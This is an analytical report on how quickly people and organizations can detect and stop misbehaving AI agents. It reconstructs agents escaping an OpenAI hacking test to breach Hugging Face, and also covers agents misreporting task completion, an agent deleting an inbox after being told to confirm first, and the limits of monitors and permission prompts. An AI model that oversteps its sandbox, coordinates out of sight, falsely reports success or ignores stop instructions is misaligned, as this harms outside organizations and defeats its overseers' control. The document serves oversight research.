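*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents in a live laboratory rather than a simulation. The agents had their own e-mail accounts, files and lasting memory, and could use the chat service Discord and run commands on a computer. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers sent them requests, some ordinary and some intended to cause trouble. The study describes eleven cases, including some in which agents obeyed people who did not own them, used resources without limit, or passed unsafe practices on to other agents.

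In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed it had not. This affects T_detect, because a manager who relies on an agent's own reports may never learn of a failure, however slowly it develops. The study was exploratory and deliberately looked for failures, so its results can't be used to estimate how often they would occur in a normal fortnight.

### The advantage of answering first

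Agents may not stay slow if their owners lose business because of it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might search for a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has outdoor seating, exchange messages with the restaurants' agents, receive offers and pay for one.

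All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Giving the customer's agent more choice did not help, and often led to worse purchases. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list makes a poor offer more likely to arrive first, and that the agent then accepts it.

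This would give the pump supplier a commercial reason to replace a careful agent with a faster one, or to let fixed software send the quotes. A seller whose agent waits for a manager to approve each price would often lose the order to a competitor whose agent doesn't. Purchasing agents that habitually take the first offer also lose a useful check. An agent that compared three suppliers would see two cartons at about $600 and one at $12, and might at least query the difference.

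Bansal and colleagues used invented restaurants and building contractors, and models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to current agents or to industrial parts. Researchers still take the effect seriously. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests booking agents' preferences on price, quality and brand, first checks whether a model simply prefers the first option. If it does, the test can't show what else the model prefers.

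## Recorded cases in which one organization's agents harmed another

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and for about a week neither company knew whose agents had done it. The break-in is unusually well documented because both companies published timelines, some exact to the minute, and OpenAI let outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts.

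OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the test, called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The agents worked in closed environments without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to see the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and many of these are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave one another notes in a shared software store.

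METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the transcripts. They warn that those agents made mistakes, so the counts are approximate.

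### From the first leak to the last action

All times below are in UTC. They come from OpenAI's report, except the times of the last recovered action and the disclosure, which come from Hugging Face.

| Time | Event | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns its own secrets to an agent | None |
| 05:04 | An agent posts Hugging Face credentials on the message board | 26 minutes |
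| 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours |
| Around midnight | An agent gets administrator-level access to a group of servers | About 19 hours |
| Sunday 12 July, 17:28 | A private dataset of 731 megabytes reaches OpenAI's systems | 37 hours |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code | 44 hours |
| 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | 58 hours |
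| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 5 days |
| Sunday 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | 8.5 days |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 9 days |

People had almost no chance to prevent the first leak. An agent uploaded a specially made dataset at 04:35, and Hugging Face's server leaked its secrets three minutes later. But the agents needed another 11 and a half hours to run a command on one of Hugging Face's servers. A team that noticed the leak within an hour and took two more hours to respond would still have finished more than eight hours before the agents ran that command.

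Hugging Face could also undo part of the harm by replacing stolen credentials, which makes the old ones useless, but nobody can take back a copy of source code. In the window formula, T_irreversible for the source code was therefore about 44 hours from the first leak. This is far longer than in any of the trading crashes and fits the latency argument well.

The agents' aims also limited the damage. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. An attacker that wanted to delete data might have caused irreversible harm as soon as it had enough access, probably by early Sunday.

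### One action every 22 seconds

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Knight Capital's faulty router made that many trades in about 12 seconds.

The pace varied a lot. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT company, gives a count for each day:

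| Day | Recovered actions | Average time between actions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| 13 July (to 14:14) | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

At these rates, a small team could in principle have read every action as it happened, contrary to the critics' description of a swarm that no human team could follow. If each action took a minute to review, three people on duty at all times could have kept up with the average pace, and six with the pace on 11 July.

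Nobody had such a list during the attack. Hugging Face assembled it afterwards, partly from logs it recovered from an outside server the agents had used as a base. It first had to decode most of the agents' material, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. During the attack, the actions were mixed in with a busy website's ordinary traffic. Most of them also failed, so a reviewer who picked a few at random might have seen nothing worth reporting. The count includes only what Hugging Face could recover, so the true number of actions may be higher.

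The failures help explain why having many agents mattered even though the pace was slow. The break-in had to happen in sequence, because an agent can't run commands on a server before somebody has found a way into it. But hundreds of agents can look for that way in at the same time. Suppose each attempt takes t seconds and succeeds with probability p. If N agents make independent attempts, the average time to the first success is roughly

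search time = t / (N × p)

With t = 60 seconds and p = 1 in 1,000, one agent would need nearly 17 hours on average, and 100 agents would need ten minutes. For an attack like this one, the latency argument has to include the time needed to find each step, which falls as agents are added, even if no agent gets faster. The real gain was smaller than the formula implies because the agents often duplicated one another's work. One agent that assigned tasks to the others complained about the duplication.

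The agents also spent time waiting for one another. By 03:06 on 13 July, they had a working attack on the software store at OpenAI, but they waited for a signal from other agents before carrying it out at 08:46, more than five and a half hours later. By contrast, an agent wrote a small program for Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds without calling a model.

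### How 700 agents came to join

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. If one agent started it, the number of participants doubled about every half hour. Over the next three hours, the number of participants rose only to 76, a doubling time of nearly six hours. The earlier formulas predict such a slowdown when few unaffected agents remain, but here it may have occurred because most of the agents then running did not need the board or had not come across it.

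Later growth depended on OpenAI launching more agents, and METR found that many more joined as further batches started on 10 and 11 July. Each new agent could start with what hundreds of earlier agents had worked out by reading the message board. A reproduction number doesn't describe this well, because messages on the board affected new agents even after the agents that wrote them had stopped running.

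The attack on Hugging Face took hours to spread through the board. About a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part at about 04:40 on Saturday, when one agent showed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers. The share began to climb quickly at about 06:00, hundreds more agents switched to the attack around noon, and the share eventually passed 90 per cent. The spread took far longer than the single decision cycle in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, probably because the board was crowded with other projects and each agent had to find the news, judge it and drop what it was doing.

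Hundreds of agents also shared the false belief that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the secret codes that the test accepts as proof of success. They had concluded this from reading the research paper on ExploitGym. The agents had worked out early on how to produce the codes, and as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so they could have submitted the codes and passed. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while Hugging Face thinks they wanted the answers to the test. On METR's account, the shared mistake played much the same role as the $12 price in the pump case.

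### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face's servers. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before they did, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software store both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

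The agents' heavy use of the store then caused it to fail late on 4 July. Staff investigated on 5 July and found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline that day, and a rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

OpenAI therefore detected a problem each time, and on 5 July it also acted within hours. In the window formula, the weak step was deciding. The staff who rebuilt the store treated the event as a software flaw, which they fixed and reported to the software's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals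 "could have triggered an earlier response".

These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Attacking software is roughly what an agent is supposed to do in a hacking test, so the staff on call on 27 June had some reason to think the run was normal.

OpenAI did not stop any of the attack while it was under way, from 11 to 13 July. The alarm that led to the agents' discovery came on 19 July and concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems.

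### The weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on Thursday 16 July 2026, states that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday. If so, T_detect, measured from the first leak, was about two days. The agents had done most of their work over the weekend.

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the attack, but the system rated their severity too low. Software that uses language models to sort alerts connected them only later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

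Automatic controls did better than people over those two days, but they were far from perfect. On 10 July, Hugging Face's website blocked some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls also refused 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys. The agents still obtained one file containing 136 keys. An agent can try something else a few seconds after a refusal, so a control that refuses requests without alerting anyone mostly just delays the agent.

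Once Hugging Face's staff understood what was happening, they tried to find out what the agents had touched by analysing the logs with commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked much of this work because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Having such a model ready beforehand would have shortened T_decide further.

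### Two companies investigating the same attack

Hugging Face blocked the agents from its systems on 13 July, but it could not control them and didn't know who was running them. Three days later it still could not tell which model they used, and it reported the break-in to the police. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that the attacker remained unidentified for about a week.

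OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but it didn't know that they had attacked anyone. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any of its data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again because its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled credentials on OpenAI's list because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realized that its own agents were the attacker (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

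Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's software store during its investigation. Each company had half of the evidence, and they matched the two within a day of comparing notes. The supplier in the pump case already knows whom to call, but here T_reach also had to include the time needed to find out whose agents were responsible, which was a week from the end of the attack.

On 9 July the agents took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on Modal's platform, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own systems were not at fault. Hugging Face's timeline dates the first command with full control to 04:01, but OpenAI's dates the first command of any kind to 08:30. The base stayed in use for four days, until Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July.

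Also on 9 July, the agents began storing files in an account at another service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They had found the account's password in a public archive. Forlini reports that OpenAI eventually counted four such accounts at four services and said on 28 July that it would notify the services' owners. That was 19 days after the agents had first used at least two of the accounts. Dubach recommends that anyone running such a test have a tested way to contact any outside organization it affects.

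### Stopping the agents did not always stop the harm

At about 01:30 on Sunday 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including nearly all of those that had been coordinating the attack. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that an outside process ended the runs. Nothing suggests that anyone was trying to stop the attack.

The remaining agents downloaded the 731-megabyte dataset 16 hours later and copied Hugging Face's source code 23 hours later, using credentials and instructions that the stopped agents had left behind. Losing so many agents probably slowed the attack, since the number of actions halved from Saturday to Sunday and fell again on Monday, but the attack still succeeded. A supervisor who relaxes after halting most of a population of agents could therefore be making a serious mistake.

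OpenAI also erased the messages on the board when it rebuilt the software store on 6 July, but by the afternoon of 8 July the agents had found another way to leave notes. Erasing the messages could not remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI says it had trained the model during the weeks when the earlier board existed, and that the training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. OpenAI owned the agents, the computers and the test, so T_reach should have been as short as it can be. Yet most of the serious damage to OpenAI's own systems came in those five and a half hours:

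- 14:43: Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.
- 15:59: Agents take full control of one of the machines that run the software store.
- 16:48: An agent creates an administrator account.
- 17:34: An agent solves the hacking task that OpenAI had set it.
- 17:37: Staff begin stopping the runs.

Staff deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, eight hours after the agent had created it. In a separate run on 19 July, agents based on another unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to make themselves administrators. Agents had stolen the store's signing key on 13 July, six days before this misuse. OpenAI reported that the research model's whole family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version still running on 29 July.

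An automatic check might have worked better. OpenAI offers its customers a tool that has a second model review an agent's risky actions before the agent can carry them out. When OpenAI ran the tool on records of the attack, the tool flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it chose the records knowing what had happened. The result is still plausible, because the second model would have had to judge only whether an action went outside the test, without understanding the whole campaign.

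### How far the case applies to trading partners

Unlike the pump case, the Hugging Face break-in involved agents from only one organization, OpenAI, while Hugging Face had only ordinary software and its own staff. The failure didn't pass through Hugging Face to its customers' agents, so the break-in can't show how quickly an error would travel along a chain of companies whose agents trade with one another, each acting as its owner intended.

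The harm nearly spread further. The agents gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code and proposed a change on 13 July, but it never became part of the software that Hugging Face distributes. If it had, other companies would have installed it without any agent contacting them, and the harm would have spread as fast as they updated their software.

OpenAI's test was also unusual, because the company had set tasks that may have been impossible, removed safeguards, and launched tens of thousands of agents with large budgets. Dubach warns against treating one such test as an estimate of how often agents attack other organizations. But Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*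 (2026), Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the first one in April. One of Anthropic's models had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

People also tend to notice incidents like these eventually. The agents at OpenAI caused an outage, set off alarms and took over servers, which led investigators to go back through months of records. They found that agents had been using other people's Hugging Face accounts since 13 May. On 26 May, agents had used credentials that six users had accidentally made public, and had set up a program on Hugging Face's website to relay their internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this earlier activity was connected to the July attack, and it seems to have done little harm. Without the July attack, probably nobody would have looked for it. Gradual pricing errors give people even less reason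 to investigate, so records like these will undercount them.

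## How long people and organizations take to notice, decide and stop an agent

In the failures described so far, the time people took to notice ranged from seconds at Knight Capital to about two days at Hugging Face. OpenAI learned only after the July attack about some of what its agents had done in May. Nobody has a reliable average for language-model agents. Reid and colleagues note that incident databases capture a failure only once it is public, and firms may keep failures private to protect their reputations. Published cases are therefore probably more dramatic than most failures, which makes them easier to notice.

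### Noticing a small error

People notice an error sooner if it is large compared with ordinary variation. Suppose a firm's daily profit has a standard deviation of 15 per cent, and an error lowers average profit by d per cent. By a common rule of thumb, someone comparing recent days with the old average can be fairly confident of a change after about n days, where

n = (2 × 15 / d)²

A 60 per cent drop is obvious on the first day. A 3 per cent drop takes 100 working days, or nearly five months, to detect, and a drop half that size would take four times as long. The agents' latency does not appear in the formula. A firm can detect the error much sooner by measuring something less noisy, such as the difference between each listed price and the cost sheet, but it has to think of that check beforehand.

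When share prices collapse, traders also all see the same alarming number on their screens. If the pump supplier's prices are only 3 per cent too low, each firm sees only ordinary business. Reid and colleagues call this a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which no single participant can see the pattern. They also describe harm that builds up from many individually reasonable actions, so an investigator may find no decisive mistake.

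Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, considers gradual failure the worse kind. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, he describes a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months because nobody set up a way to see them. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement. He also warns that an agent could take a bad action and then "a thousand more in 20 seconds before anyone notices". That rate, 50 actions per second, would require 250 agents taking five seconds per step, or one agent that had written a script.

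### What users do with permission prompts

Many agents ask a person for permission before they act, which should give that person time to decide. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did this by default for a long time. Users could also turn the prompts off, and they could interrupt the agent if they saw it going wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by watching it and stepping in when needed.

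Most interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The 9 per cent interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users would catch.

In the same study, Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Reviewers in the earlier staffing example checked 1 per cent of actions, so they could in principle check every irreversible action if a filter could pick them out. However, Claude made these classifications itself, and nearly half of the calls were for software work, where people can undo most changes. Agents that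 place orders and release payments probably take irreversible actions more often.

Some form of human involvement was also visible for fewer tool calls on complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest ones (87 per cent). Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests they see. This rate proves little on its own, since most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge. About 62 per cent have at some point avoided prompts by bypassing permissions or telling Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

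### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic paid for a study of whether 1,053 professional testers would catch dangerous requests. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it.

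Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Anthropic's automatic check, in which a second model reviews each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so adding a human reviewer to it would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who spends a minute on each request, as in the earlier staffing example, reaches 50 within the first hour. The calculations in that example count how many reviews a team can complete and assume that each review is useful.

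Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was about to replace the prompts with its automatic check. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and someone guarding a company's live database might read more carefully. But the lack of risk doesn't explain the drop over a session as easily, since the early and late prompts came up in the same artificial setting.

### Automation bias and oversight saturation

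*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. Reid and colleagues include it in *oversight saturation*, in which agents produce more activity than their supervisors can properly examine. Reviewers come to trust the output and stop forming their own view. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and eventually they may lose the skill to judge the work. Saturation can set in long before anything goes wrong, so a company may not know that its reviewers are no longer examining what they approve.

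*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to a problem that Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. The paper cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. It is a position paper that reviews other people's studies, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. It also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt agents more.

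Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch. They also propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the company must add reviewers, pause less important agents or slow the agents down. Slowing the agents uses latency as a safety measure, but the company has to do it deliberately when the queue grows, because agents that happen to be slow can still overwhelm their reviewers.

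### Supervising one agent

People do better when they watch a single agent closely. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or an extra item slipped into the shopping basket. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others by watching a recording, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with its actions.

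| Manipulative design | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced sharing of information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |
| Average of all 16 designs | 72% | 85% |

The paper says supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. Each condition had only about 11 people per task, so one person can shift a result by about nine percentage points. The average is therefore more informative than the result for any single task.

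Participants often avoided the trick without recognizing it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This is encouraging, because it means a person can stop an agent in time without understanding the failure. But supervision narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was looking at. They noticed fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone, and some never looked at the products the agent had passed over. A purchasing manager who watches an agent order seals at $12 might never see another supplier's price of $600.

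Participants almost always examined the request when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, but Anthropic's testers clearly did not. The number of requests may explain much of the difference, since Operator asked rarely and Claude Code can ask dozens of times a day. If so, a company would oversee its agents better if they asked about a few well-chosen actions rather than every action.

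### The survey of US banks

Someone who notices a failure also needs the authority to stop it. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products and services, surveyed 230 US banking professionals for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). The American Banker article's figure of 72 per cent comes from this survey, but the survey does not support the headline's implication that 72 per cent of US banks lack kill switches or a way to report failures of their AI models.

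The survey question was, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Respondents chose one of four areas:

| Area | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reporting AI failures to regulators | 37.83% |
| Kill switches for models | 34.35% |
| Compensating or otherwise helping customers | 15.65% |
| Preparing for attacks | 12.17% |

The first two rows add up to 72 per cent. But respondents had to name a weakest area even if their bank was good at all four. The 72 per cent could therefore include banks that had a well-tested kill switch but were even better in the other areas, and leave out banks that had no kill switch but whose staff worried more about attacks. The true share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 72 per cent. The survey also counted individuals rather than banks, and its questions covered AI models in general rather than agents.

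Corporate Compliance Insights describes the result more accurately, as the two areas where respondents felt least prepared. These do seem to be common weak points, since any two areas would have received about half of the answers if people had chosen at random. Wolters Kluwer goes further and concludes that the low scores for the other areas don't mean banks are better prepared there. The survey provides no evidence on whether they are.

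A bank with an off switch still has to decide who may use it. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that a bank needs a rehearsed plan stating who has the authority to stop a system, what triggers the stop, what replaces the system, and who informs the regulator and customers. Knight Capital had no such guidance. Meghji adds that a bank should be able to slow or restrict a system before stopping it completely, because a sudden shutdown can itself do harm. This option should also shorten T_decide, since staff need less certainty to slow an agent down than to shut it off.

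### Stopping one's own agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment and safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox anyway. "I couldn’t stop it from my phone," she wrote on X (Fortune, 2026). She had to run to her Mac mini, the desktop computer where the agent was working. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of e-mails.

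Yue noticed the problem as it happened, knew whose agent it was and had the authority to stop it. T_detect and T_decide must have been very short, so most of the delay was T_reach, the time it took her to get to the machine. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces a message she sent afterwards, in which she says the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer. A stop order that the agent has to read and obey is unreliable, because the agent may already be ignoring its instructions. A switch that cuts off the agent's access or power directly works better.

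One switch may not be enough to stop a larger system. Reid and colleagues describe agents that start other agents and delegate work to them. If the supervising agent stops, the others may continue unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown command pass automatically to every agent further down, and that each agent stop by itself after a time limit. The time limit is slower than the command but works even if nobody knows the agent is still running.

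### Stopping another organization's agent

The pump supplier can't kill the processes on its customers' computers. To get a customer's agents stopped, it has to reach someone there with the authority to act and persuade them with evidence.

Contacting customers takes time even when the supplier knows who they all are. In the first example, which allows 40 minutes for calls, the supplier would need 30 people to call all 300 customers at four minutes per call. When the other party is unknown, as at Hugging Face, finding out whom to call can take a week. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which investigators can identify an agent but not the organization responsible for it, for example because several users share the same credentials.

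The person who answers then has to decide whether to believe the caller. A rival could easily sabotage a carrier that halts bookings whenever someone claims an emergency. The supplier has records of its own mistake, but each customer's records show a valid order at the listed price. The customer may also prefer to keep the cheap seals. Reid and colleagues note that once an action has reached another organization, the first organization can't reverse it alone, and recourse runs "at human or legal speed".

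A company may find no procedure for challenging what another company's agent has done. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources about agents. Forty clearly showed how an agent's use of tools was controlled, and 37 showed how its activity was recorded. Only six clearly showed where someone could intervene, two showed how to recover from a wrong action, and one showed how a user or an affected person could challenge it. These numbers describe public documents, not how many companies have such procedures. But even if a carrier has a procedure, a shipper whose truck the carrier's agent has given away can't use it without knowing about it.

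### Holding the harm until a person arrives

People can intervene effectively without reviewing every step if something else limits the harm until they arrive. The clearest evidence comes from trading, where a five-second automatic pause ended the fall in futures in 2010 and automatic blocks held back most of Citigroup's mistaken order until the trader noticed it. A fast path also worked in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

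The best evidence on language-model agents comes from the study in which Anthropic's automatic check caught 89 per cent of dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the check may not explain the whole difference. In a separate test with attacks designed to get past the check, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it.

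As Willison points out, a check that catches 89 per cent still lets 11 per cent through. The misses matter more if they are correlated. If 300 agents attempt the same harmful action, about 33 get through when the check judges each one independently, but all 300 get through if it makes the same mistake every time. After blocking an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, Anthropic's check returns to manual approval by a person, who has at least had some warning by then.

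Anthropic's check may also miss a bad purchase. It screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and an order for cheap seals might look like what the customer wanted. A fixed limit works without anyone judging whether an order makes sense, but it has to apply to the right quantity. Suppose each customer's agent may spend $500 without approval. At $12 a carton, it could buy 41 cartons that should have cost $24,600. If all 300 customers' agents did this, the supplier would lose more than $7 million without any agent exceeding its limit. A cap on the number of cartons would protect the supplier far better, and the supplier could enforce it in its own ordering system.

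A delay before orders become final, which Reid and colleagues call a cancellation window, would help with mistakes that the cap misses. If the payments in the pump case had to wait two hours before settling, T_irreversible would rise from 20 to 140 minutes. Detection, decision and telephone calls would still take 8 + 5 + 40 = 53 minutes, so the intervention window would be 87 minutes instead of −33. However, every legitimate payment would also have to wait two hours, which some businesses could not accept. The delay also would not help with a 3 per cent pricing error that takes months to notice.
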